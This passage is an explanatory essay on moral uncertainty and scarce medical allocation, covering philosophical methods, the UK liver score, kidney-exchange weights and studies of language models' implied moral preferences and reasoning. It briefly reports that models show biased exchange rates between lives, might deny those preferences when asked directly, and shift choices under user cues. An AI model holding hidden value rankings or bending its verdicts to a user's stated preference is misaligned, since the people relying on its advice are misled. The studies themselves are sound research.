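The physician may be unable to choose a weight because she is unsure about ethics itself. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know all the facts about both options and still not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

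One response to moral uncertainty is to follow the theory that seems most likely to be true. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the result then depends on how one counts theories. Someone might have 90 per cent confidence in utilitarianism, split evenly between ten versions of it, and 10 per cent in egoism. They would then follow egoism, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9 per cent. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids this problem, but it ignores how much is at stake under each theory.

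MacAskill and colleagues defend maximising expected choiceworthiness as a default rule that takes the stakes into account. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence (degree of belief) in that theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose the physician has a credence of 0.6 in a theory centred on her duty to her own patient and 0.4 in one centred on equal treatment.

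| Option | Duty to patient (0.6) | Equal treatment (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an exception | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Keep the rule | 6 | 9 | 7.2 |

She should keep the rule, even though she thinks the theory that favours the exception is more likely to be true. This is because the options differ by nine points under the equal-treatment theory and by only four under the other.

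The verdict depends on the unit used for the equal-treatment scores. If the scores of 0 and 9 are divided by three, the totals become 6 for the exception and 4.8 for the rule, and the verdict reverses even though the theory has not changed. MacAskill and colleagues explain that many theories supply only an interval scale, on which the ratios between differences have meaning but the size of the unit does not. Temperature is similar, since switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change the weather. To add the two columns, the physician needs an exchange rate between the theories, and neither theory contains one. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, and they disagree about whether such comparisons are possible even in principle.

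One proposed solution gives each theory equal influence by rescaling its scores to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. With two options, this makes the gap between them equally large under both theories, so the theory with the higher credence determines the choice and the physician makes the exception. However, Newberry and Ord warn that rescaling can conflict with principles of rational choice. This happens in the present case if we add a third option, a risky transfer to a distant hospital, which scores 0 on duty to the patient and 4.5 on equal treatment. Dividing each theory's scores by their new standard deviation (the square root of the variance) gives totals of about 1.5 for the exception, 1.9 for the rule and 0.5 for the transfer. Adding the transfer means the physician should now keep the rule, even though the transfer has the lowest total.

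Another objection concerns fanaticism. If the physician has a credence of just 0.01 in a theory that scores any breach of a published rule at −1,000, that theory takes ten points off the exception, enough to outweigh everything else. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) treats the problem as one of combining the welfare of a society's members, and proposes methods that a tiny credence cannot dominate.

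### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. He offered this as a metaphor and thought it probably not exactly right. Newberry and Ord develop it into a procedure in which the delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises before each votes for one option. They tentatively favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 40 per cent of the votes has a 40 per cent chance of winning.

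Proportional chances give a minority something to bargain with. Under majority rule, the 60 delegates for duty to the patient could ignore the 40 for equal treatment. Under proportional chances, a vote without a deal gives the first group an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 and the second 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. Suppose a delegate proposes a 24-hour trial of intensive care, open to every patient just below the threshold whenever a bed is free. If this scores 9 on the first theory and 6 on the second, both groups do better by accepting it. Dividing the equal-treatment scores by three doesn't change this, since the deal then scores 2 against 1.2 for the vote. Each group compares the deal only with its own prospects, so the delegates don't need to convert one theory's scores into the other's.

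The parliament also has drawbacks. Its result depends on who thinks of the compromise and on the voting rules, and Newberry and Ord describe their proposal as a family of methods. They would rely on common sense to decide which motions come to a vote. If the delegates find no compromise, a random draw decides whether the patient gets the bed, which would be hard to explain to her family. The parliament seems most useful as a way to look for options that several theories can accept.

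### Options that resist ranking

Every method so far has assumed that one option is better or that the two are equally good. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz denied that this is always true. He called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Options that lack a common unit are not necessarily incommensurable, since people can often rank things they cannot measure. Raz had in mind choices such as whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist, where each may be a good life and neither need be better.

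The main argument for such cases is the small-improvement argument. Applied to the bed, it runs as follows.

1. Making the exception is not better than keeping the rule, and keeping the rule is not better than making the exception.
2. A slightly improved exception, in which the patient also has a more comfortable recovery, is better than the original exception.
3. The improved exception is still not better than keeping the rule.
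4. If the original exception and the rule were equally good, anything better than the exception would also be better than the rule.
5. Therefore they are not equally good, and none of the three usual relations holds between them.

Premise 2 is hard to deny, and premise 4 follows from what it means for two things to be equally good. The dispute is about premises 1 and 3. One reply is that one option is better but the physician can't tell which. Another, which John Broome has developed, is that "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and it may similarly be indeterminate whether the exception is better than the rule. If so, nobody is entitled to assert premise 1 outright, and a small improvement would not settle the matter for the same reason that losing one hair does not make a man clearly bald.

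Ruth Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but thinks that such options are still comparable. She calls the relation between them parity, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her argument starts with Mozart and a very bad artist, who is plainly less creative. If the bad artist were improved in tiny steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, no single step could make him incomparable with Mozart. Mozart and Michelangelo must therefore be comparable, though neither is better and they are not exactly equal. This argument is open to challenge because reasoning by tiny steps is notorious for leading to false conclusions when a term is vague. Chang replies to the vagueness view that if a form requires a borderline man to be listed as bald or not bald, a coin toss can settle the matter and no real question remains, whereas after a coin toss between two careers, something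 important still seems unresolved.

A system that always returns a ranking cannot represent the pattern in the small-improvement argument. At *w* = 0.5, the two options tie at 5.5. If the patient's score for the exception rises from 8 to 8.1, its total becomes 5.55 and the system recommends it. If Raz is right, the exception is still not the better option, and the physician may reasonably choose either. If Chang is right, the options are on a par and the physician can also commit herself to one of them, which itself gives her a reason to choose it. A hospital could likewise commit itself to putting equal treatment first. Software that picks a winner on a difference of 0.05 would make that commitment for the hospital, and would make the same one in every hospital that bought it.

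The vagueness view also counts against false precision, because a precise answer would depend on picking one of many equally acceptable weights. A better-designed system could try every weight the committee considers reasonable and return a ranking only when all of them produce the same one. As the weight rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the exception's score rises from 5.0 to 6.0 and the rule's falls from 5.8 to 5.2. The ranking reverses within that range, so the system should return none. MacAskill and colleagues allow for theories that leave some options unranked in this way. Someone would still have to allocate the bed, but the physician would know that the calculation had not settled the choice.

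### The weights implied by language models' choices

An LLM has no visible *w*, but researchers can try to infer one from its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, and fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, the utility of outcome *x* varies from one answer to the next around a mean μₓ with variance σₓ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

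P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the means into a probability. If the gap is zero, the model should choose *x* half the time. If the gap equals the combined spread in the denominator, the model should choose *x* 84 per cent of the time. The fit was good for large models, and fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle in which a model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

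Mazeika and colleagues compared lives across countries by varying the number of people saved in each country and fitting the curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, with separate values of *a* and *b* for each country. The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. American lives also ranked below Chinese lives, which ranked below Pakistani lives. The model might deny these preferences if asked directly.

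The ranking is much stronger evidence than the figure of ten. Because the curve is logarithmic, converting a gap in utility back into a number of lives requires an exponential, so small errors in the utilities become large errors in the rate. With *a* = 1, a gap of 2.3 gives a rate of ten to one, while a gap of 1.6 gives five to one. The question is also ambiguous, because the model is asked which state of the world is preferable without being told that anyone will die as a result of its answer. It could reasonably treat the options as two pieces of news, which is a different task from allocating a bed.

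The format also prevents the method from detecting incommensurability or parity. A model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot indicate that neither option is better. If it splits its answers evenly, the fitted utilities will be equal, but options on a par might also produce an even split. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's preferences may have gaps, but they use decisiveness as a sign of completeness. The small-improvement argument suggests a sharper test, which is to improve one option slightly and see whether the even split persists.

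Later research has largely confirmed the rankings but cast doubt on the rates. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) put the same choices to five models in different settings, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The overall order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the smallest, and the rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89. These rates are ratios of utilities rather than numbers of lives, so the factors do not translate directly into a margin of error for the ten-to-one figure, but they show that a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to another. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world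 regions when writing a school essay, but for none when writing a news article.

A question asked without a setting is no more neutral than one asked with a setting. Trhlik and colleagues found that it produced its own distinct pattern of answers, often an outlier. Sensitivity to context also does not clearly fade as models improve, since Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models and the smallest model was the least.

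Deliberate pressure also changes models' choices. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups they would prefer to be saved from death, and added short cues such as "I personally would prefer to save" one of the groups. The cues moved the choice rate by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 points when the researchers only repeated the question. Of the statistically significant shifts, 17.7 per cent went against the cue. When the models reasoned before answering, a user's stated preference had less effect, but worked examples had more.

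It is also unclear how far the inferred utilities guide what models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, replicated the coherent rankings in seven newer models, where the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices held back from the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Texts written for a high-ranked outcome beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The test could detect differences in quality, because urging the models to try hard produced a 76.8 per cent win rate.

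This counts against the idea that the models are working towards the outcomes they rank highly. It is weaker evidence about moral advice, because a model can recommend an outcome without working towards it. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' advice on donations did follow their measured preferences. Gandhi and Balas found biased choices between patients, which is another reason not to dismiss implied weights as an artefact of odd questions.

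Another way to infer weights is to vary the features of a dilemma at random and measure how much each one changes the choice. Takemoto (2026) did this for 75 model configurations in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, using the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The nine features include the people's age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they are crossing legally. Larger models came closer to the average human weights, but a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21 per cent. Whether a closer match is desirable depends on the feature, because the human averages include whatever weight people gave to fitness and social status.

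Some designers would use an LLM to work out the user's weights instead of supplying its own. The model turns a person's description of what she cares about into numbers, and a separate program uses them to rank the options. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a single stable utility in dollars could reproduce such numbers and found that it could not. An adviser of this kind could apply the physician's principles without arithmetic errors and still give her a value of *w* that depends on how the program asked for it. Because the verdict flips at 0.5, she would need to see the value of *w* and be able to change it.

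## One person's claim against effects on the whole system

When a hospital committee scored the options for its last intensive-care bed, it put the patient in one column and everyone else in another, headed "system". The second column combined different kinds of effects. Later patients might die for lack of a bed, the public might trust the hospital slightly less, and physicians might find a rule easier to break next time. In a conflict between an individual and the system, what the hospital owes to an identifiable person conflicts with how its choice affects a rule, a queue or a population.

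People who argue about such conflicts often treat three questions as one: whether it matters how many people would lose out on each side, whether small benefits to many people can outweigh a grave loss to one, and whether to break a good rule when doing so would improve only the case at hand. These questions need separate answers, because someone can think that five lives count for more than one and still think that no number of mild disappointments is as bad as a death.

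### Whether the numbers count

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagined six people who will die without a certain drug. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give all six the same chance. He argued that each person stands to lose only their own life, so nobody suffers five deaths.

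John Rawls made a related objection to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One person may sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but when a society does the same, the loss and the gain can fall on different people. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons.

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon answered Taurek with a tie-breaking argument. If a rescuer can save either Ann or Bob, their claims balance, so the rescuer may toss a coin. If Carol could be saved along with Bob and the rescuer still tosses the coin, Carol's presence has made no difference, and she can complain of being treated as if she were not there. Her claim should therefore break the tie. Michael Otsuka objected that Carol's claim breaks the tie only when combined with Bob's, since on its own it would just balance Ann's. If so, the argument does add claims together, and it will persuade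 only people who already allow some adding, as most people do.

A weighted lottery is a compromise between saving the five and tossing a fair coin. It gives the five of Taurek's six people who can be saved together a five-in-six chance of rescue, and the person on his own a one-in-six chance. The expected number of deaths is then about 1.7, compared with one if the rescuer simply saves the five and three if the rescuer tosses a fair coin. Using the lottery to be fair to the person on his own therefore adds about 0.7 expected deaths compared with saving the five.

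An intensive-care bed holds one patient at a time, so the number of people affected depends mainly on how long each patient stays. If the patient below the threshold would need twelve days and later patients would need about four each, admitting her could displace three people. The physician knows only the current patient's identity, which makes refusing her harder, but the later patients will also be identifiable people when they arrive.

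### Small benefits to many people

In Scanlon's best-known example, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon holds that the station must rescue him at once, however many people are watching. He compares people's objections one at a time. Jones can object to an hour of agony, and no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong.

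Alastair Norcross replied that people accept such trades all the time. A much lower speed limit would save lives, yet few people think a government must impose one, even though the public gains mostly convenience from driving faster. Scanlon's defenders can answer that each driver accepts a small risk in return for a benefit, whereas Jones is already being hurt for the benefit of others. This answer works less well for pedestrians who never drive.

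Alex Voorhoeve has defended a middle position, in which claims add up only if each is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Many lost legs might outweigh a life, but no number of sore throats could. The position fits most people's reactions, though someone has to decide how strong a claim must be to count.

In the case of the bed, this view separates effects that the committee's second column combines. A later patient who would die without intensive care has a claim as serious as the current patient's. Mild annoyance among people who hear about the exception does not count against the current patient's life, however many of them there are. But distrust does count if it leads people to delay going to hospital until it is too late, because lives are then at stake. A single score of 7 for "system" does not show which of these effects the committee had in mind, and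 software that receives only the score cannot recover that information.

### Breaking a good rule once

The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good. Rawls, in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), pointed out that justifying a practice differs from justifying an act within it. A baseball player cannot claim a fourth strike by arguing that it would be best this time. An admission threshold is less rigid than the rules of baseball, since hospitals allow exceptions. Rawls's distinction still matters, because the hospital has to choose a practice for making exceptions.

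Suppose physicians make 100 exceptions to a hospital rule each year, each time believing that this will do more good than following it. In 70 cases they are right and gain one unit of benefit per case. In the other 30 they are wrong and lose four units per case. The total is 70 − 120 = −50, so the hospital would have done better to forbid all exceptions. Better prediction strengthens the case for discretion. If a more accurate forecasting tool reduced the mistakes to 10, the total would be 90 − 40 = +50, and the hospital should allow exceptions.

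A physician can make an exception to the threshold once, on a quiet night, for reasons that may never recur, but a program that admits a patient at 28 per cent will tend to admit every similar patient, which amounts to a new rule. The new rule may well be better than the old one, for example if it lowers the threshold when the unit is quiet. But the hospital should then assess and publish it as a rule rather than let it build up from individual recommendations.

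### What the machine would need to know

Some effects on the whole system can be calculated, given the right data. Suppose intensive care would raise the current patient's chance of recovery from 10 to 28 per cent, a gain of 18 points, and a typical later patient's from 20 to 60 per cent, a gain of 40. Let *p* be the probability that such a patient arrives while the bed is occupied and cannot get one elsewhere. Holding the bed is then worth 40*p* points, which is more than the gain from admitting the current patient if *p* is above 0.45. Records of past arrivals, lengths of stay and transfers could provide a reasonable estimate of *p*. The calculation also shows a weakness in the hospital's rule, which is based only on the chance of recovery with treatment. Under that rule, the hospital would admit someone whose chance rises from 45 to 60 per cent and refuse someone whose chance rises from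 zero to 28.

Estimating the effect of precedent requires different records, showing how often physicians have made exceptions, how those patients fared, and whether requests increased afterwards. The effect on trust is even harder to estimate. Surveys, complaints and donor registrations offer some evidence, but hardly anything connects them to a single admission. A designer might leave trust out because nobody can measure it, or put in an invented number, and either choice changes the system's judgement.

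A general chatbot has none of this information unless the user supplies it. In *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), five language models played a professor who receives email requests for a paywalled article, a private dataset or a CV. When a request arrived alone, every model approved it. Preferences appeared only when the models had to choose between two people. Three large models then favoured requesters from poorer countries, and two small ones favoured requesters from the Global North. Approving every email was reasonable, since a copy sent to one person takes nothing from another. But a hospital bed given to one patient is unavailable to others, and a physician who describes only her own patient to the chatbot leaves out their competing claims.

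### The UK liver score

Since 2018, the UK has allocated livers from deceased donors using a system that trades patients off against each other. Before then, according to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that most countries have relied on urgency because survival after a transplant is hard to predict. The UK planners wanted to count both urgency and survival after transplant. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that they simulated allocation by need, by outcome after transplant and by the difference between the two, and that allocating by the difference reduced deaths on the waiting list and maximised years of life.

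The result is the Transplant Benefit Score, a pair of statistical models much simpler than an LLM. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the procedure. Super-urgent patients and some other groups come first. For most other adults, the steps are as follows.

1. When a liver becomes available, the program selects patients of a suitable blood group whose weight is within 20 kilograms of the donor's.
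2. It predicts how long each patient would survive without a transplant, which is the measure of need.
3. It predicts how long the same patient would survive with this particular liver, which is the measure of utility. The two predictions draw on 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor.
4. It subtracts the first prediction from the second to get the score.
5. The service offers the liver to the patient with the highest score, and then to the next if the first offer fails.

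Both predictions stop at five years, so a patient who would live for forty years after the operation gets credit for five at most. Without a transplant, a typical prediction is 0.7 years of life for a 65-year-old and 2.4 for a 35-year-old. With one, both are predicted to live for about 4.4 of the next five years, so the older patient scores 3.7 years and the younger scores 2.0. If they would actually live 12 and 30 years after a transplant, the gains would be about 11 and 28 years, and the younger patient would score higher.

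Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, attribute the five-year cap on predicted survival to convenience, since the developers had five years of follow-up data readily available and lacked longer records. A patient group warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that the cap would understate how much younger people stood to gain. Under the cap, predicted survival with a transplant is about 4.5 years for most groups of patients, so it hardly affects the ranking, and a score meant to measure benefit mostly measures need.

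BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than patients over 60, and that the gap had grown to 156 days under the new system. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, was one of those waiting. Narayanan and colleagues recount that she learned by accident that the score existed, then found out that her doctors could not override it and that she could not appeal.

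A longer horizon would remove the handicap without necessarily putting the young first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients with and without transplants over a longer period. The gain was 4.9 years for people under 30, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those 70 and over. The comparison is imperfect because people who receive transplants differ from those who do not, but it suggests that the strongest complaint is about the cap, and that "years gained" would not by itself give every young patient priority.

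Critics also found an outright error. The developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, and the score could predict longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. According to Narayanan and colleagues, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. The problem was hard to see in either model alone, and researchers found it by simulating patients.

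The transplant service replied that its first duty was to stop people dying on the list. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that "any adjustment to favour one particular group will inevitably disadvantage another group". This is true whenever organs are scarce, but it doesn't justify the current distribution. The service's own results are mixed. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, between 6 and 12 per cent of adult patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before the scheme. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme has saved lives, but suspect that this is because of national sharing and better estimates of need.

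The service re-estimated the models in October 2022, which addressed the cancer problem, and removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the non-cancer models in May 2023, but it kept the five-year horizon. In April 2025, seven patient groups asked in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) for a longer horizon, a published and peer-reviewed calculation, and some consideration of quality of life. One patient had planned suicide while waiting. A review committee then recommended a score that was based on need, included quality of life, and did not use age without adjustment. It also recommended a right of appeal. PSC Support welcomed this in *NLOS*, its response to the draft, but complained that changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years. In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation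 would follow.

Narayanan and colleagues see the score as part of a drift towards utilitarianism, which is easier to calculate than other ethical theories. They seem right about the drift, but less so about this dispute. When there is one liver, Scanlon's method of comparing complaints also favours the person who would lose most without it. The dispute has mainly been about whether to measure that loss over five years or a lifetime, and whether to count only survival or also whether the patient's life is bearable.

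The scheme also still allows some exceptions, largely by accident. About a quarter of the livers transplanted since 2018 came from donors whose hearts had stopped. These livers still go to centres, which can choose the patient. PSC Support, which represents people with a bile-duct disease that often begins in early adulthood, calls this a lifeline for some of these patients.

### Public judgements in kidney exchange

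The weight on age in the liver score came from a gap in the data. Freedman, Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, took their weights from the public instead. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with each other. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and often several sets tie.

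Freedman and colleagues first asked people which characteristics ought to affect priority for a kidney. They then built eight patient profiles from three of the answers: age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem or skin cancer in remission). They asked 289 people to choose who should get the kidney in each of the 28 possible pairs, and used a statistical model to turn the choices into weights.

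| Patient | Weight |
|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 1.00 |
| 30, rarely drinks, past cancer | 0.24 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.10 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 0.07 |
| 30, drinks heavily, past cancer | 0.04 |
| 70, rarely drinks, past cancer | 0.02 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.01 |
| 70, drinks heavily, past cancer | 0.003 |

The predicted share of people who prefer one patient to another is the first patient's weight divided by the sum of both weights. The healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily has a weight of 0.10 and the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks has 0.07, so about 60 per cent of people are predicted to prefer the 30-year-old (0.10/(0.10 + 0.07)). The ratio of two weights therefore reflects how lopsided the vote was, not how much more one life is worth than another.

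The algorithm uses the weights only to break ties between sets with the same number of transplants, so no patient's profile can reduce the total. This is a cautious way to use the public's contestable judgements about age and drinking. In simulations, the exact weights mattered little beyond the ranking they implied, but low-ranked patients received fewer kidneys than under a system without priorities.

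### Language models choosing between patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on the same 28 comparisons and on scenarios from two other studies of human choices. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, so the results describe systems well behind the current ones.

When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the human majority, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They agreed less reliably when the patients differed in how many dependants they had. People favoured the patient with more family members to support, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

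The models differed more from people when the patients' characteristics conflicted. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but would choose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two Gemini models reproduced the human order exactly, while many of the others put drinking first. Some models applied something close to a strict priority rule. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the lighter drinker whatever the patients' age and health, and both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient.

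In scenarios that Dickerson and colleagues took from a third study because people disagree about them, the models gave more weight than people did to expected years gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list. People were also willing to let a patient's children make up for a worse criminal record, but most models did not allow this.

Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it the most of any model, though far less than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

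Training only partly helped. The researchers fine-tuned four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more choices from each person. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 58 per cent of choices to 77 per cent, about as accurate as a simple decision tree. The models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped.

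### Whether to match people's answers, and when to toss a coin

Dickerson and colleagues criticise the models because their answers vary so little. In the first set of scenarios, 17 per cent of human responses went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent for the models. They argue that a deployed model answers the same question many times, so its spread of answers should resemble the public's. This standard seems wrong for allocating organs. The human figure reflects disagreement between people, most of whom may be sure of their own view. A model that imitated it would give the kidney to the less favoured patient about one time in six, and no one could give a reason to the patient who was passed over. It would be better for the model to choose consistently and report that many people would disagree.

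Matching the majority is not obviously right either. The survey respondents had no specified medical training, and their penalty for heavy drinking may include prejudice as well as a view about responsibility. Public judgement is more useful as a sign that a score needs checking. Freedman and colleagues' respondents strongly favoured the young, while the UK liver score favoured the old, though nobody had decided that it should. Such a large gap doesn't prove the score wrong, but it should have made someone look for the cause, as the patient group did in 2015.

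The models' reluctance to toss a coin is a more serious fault. A coin toss is right when the claims are equal, or when the evidence doesn't show which is stronger, because any other way of choosing would bring in something irrelevant. Hosseini suggests in Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026) that people may toss coins to avoid responsibility for the outcome, which would be a poor excuse where one patient clearly stands to gain far more.

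The UK liver scheme already contains a lottery. Some patients have conditions, such as unbearable itching, that ruin their lives without greatly increasing their risk of death, so they would rarely be offered a liver on the basis of a survival score. They have a separate, smaller list, ordered by waiting time. For each liver that gets to this stage, a random draw picks the main list with 90 per cent probability and the smaller list with 10 per cent, roughly in line with its share of patients. In the scheme's first ninety months, the draw sent 491 of 4,910 livers to the smaller list. This is much like the weighted lottery proposed in reply to Taurek, and it means the service does not have to convert suffering into an equivalent number of days of survival.

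Within the main list, by contrast, NHS Blood and Transplant treats two patients as tied only if their scores match to five decimal places. The score is in days, so the last decimal place represents less than a second of predicted life. It would be fairer to draw lots between patients whose scores differ by less than the margin of error. Similarly, the intensive-care unit could remove the sudden drop at 30 per cent by giving patients with estimates between 25 and 35 per cent a chance of admission that rises with the estimate. A language model could help to judge whether a case is close enough for a draw, but it should not make the draw itself. Dickerson and colleagues cite research in which models failed to randomise properly.

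## Moral competence: how well current models reason about ethics

Suppose the physician with one free intensive-care bed asks a chatbot what to do, and it advises her to keep the hospital's rule. The model may have taken account of later patients' claims, repeated the verdict that usually accompanies such cases in its training text, or leaned towards "no" because of how she worded the question. A model that took account of those claims is more likely to give good advice when the details change.

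Moral competence is the ability to identify moral considerations, weigh them and reach a reasonable verdict for the right reasons. In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) contrast it with moral performance, which is only the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs. They warn that a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any. Seeming wise differs from both because it also depends on the reader.

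Most tests have measured performance. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the ethics of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and three-quarters compared the verdicts with a reference answer, often the opinion of paid online workers. Only three papers tested whether a model detects that it needs more information. None investigated whether a model's stated reasons led to its verdict.

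Snoswell and colleagues doubt that most moral questions have a single reference answer, because reasonable people disagree about them. They would expect a model, as people expect each other, to avoid clearly unreasonable verdicts, justify its views, treat similar cases alike and make only understandable mistakes.

### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas. In 586, the model advises someone, such as a person wondering whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In the other 414, the model has to act by itself, for example as a research system that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with a background in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote the criteria for judging responses, at least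 20 per dilemma and 23,018 in total. A second expert reviewed each dilemma's list.

Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. A response earns the weight of a positive criterion by meeting it and the weight of a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes. The score is the weight earned as a percentage of the total, ignoring minus signs. A very short list for the intensive-care case might work like this:

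| Criterion | Weight | Response | Weight earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the claims of later patients | +3 | Does so | 3 |
| Explains how the margin of error in the 28 per cent estimate affects the decision | +2 | Omits it | 0 |
| Considers what an ordinary ward could do for the patient | +2 | Omits it | 0 |
| Suggests altering the estimate to get round the rule | −3 | Does not suggest it | 3 |

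The response scores 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent. An empty response would score 30 per cent because it doesn't suggest fraud, but negative criteria carry only about a tenth of the weight in the real test.

Two responses with opposite conclusions can both score well. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write good 500-word analyses for each side of 30 dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is a perfect score, and the difference was not statistically significant. These averages also help interpret the models' results, because they show that even a trained philosopher's careful analysis can fall well short of full marks.

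The language model GPT-oss-120b decides whether a response meets each criterion. Its decisions scored about 76 out of 100 for agreement with human experts, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly credited criteria. GPT-5 scored slightly higher but cost about 80 times as much.

Chiu and colleagues mainly scored "thinking traces", the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. They tested 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the traces satisfied 81.1 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harm, 52.7 per cent of those on identifying considerations, and 47.9 per cent of those on logical process, which concern how the response integrates considerations and trades them off. Models' scores on mathematics and coding tests did not predict their scores on this one.

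The traces are awkward to score because the companies behind closed models usually release only summaries of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces scored lowest at identifying considerations, at 32.1 per cent. But when Zhu and Lazar scored the final answers of 13 models against the same human criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, at 75.1 per cent. Its low trace score probably reflects what the summaries left out.

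### When models write the criteria

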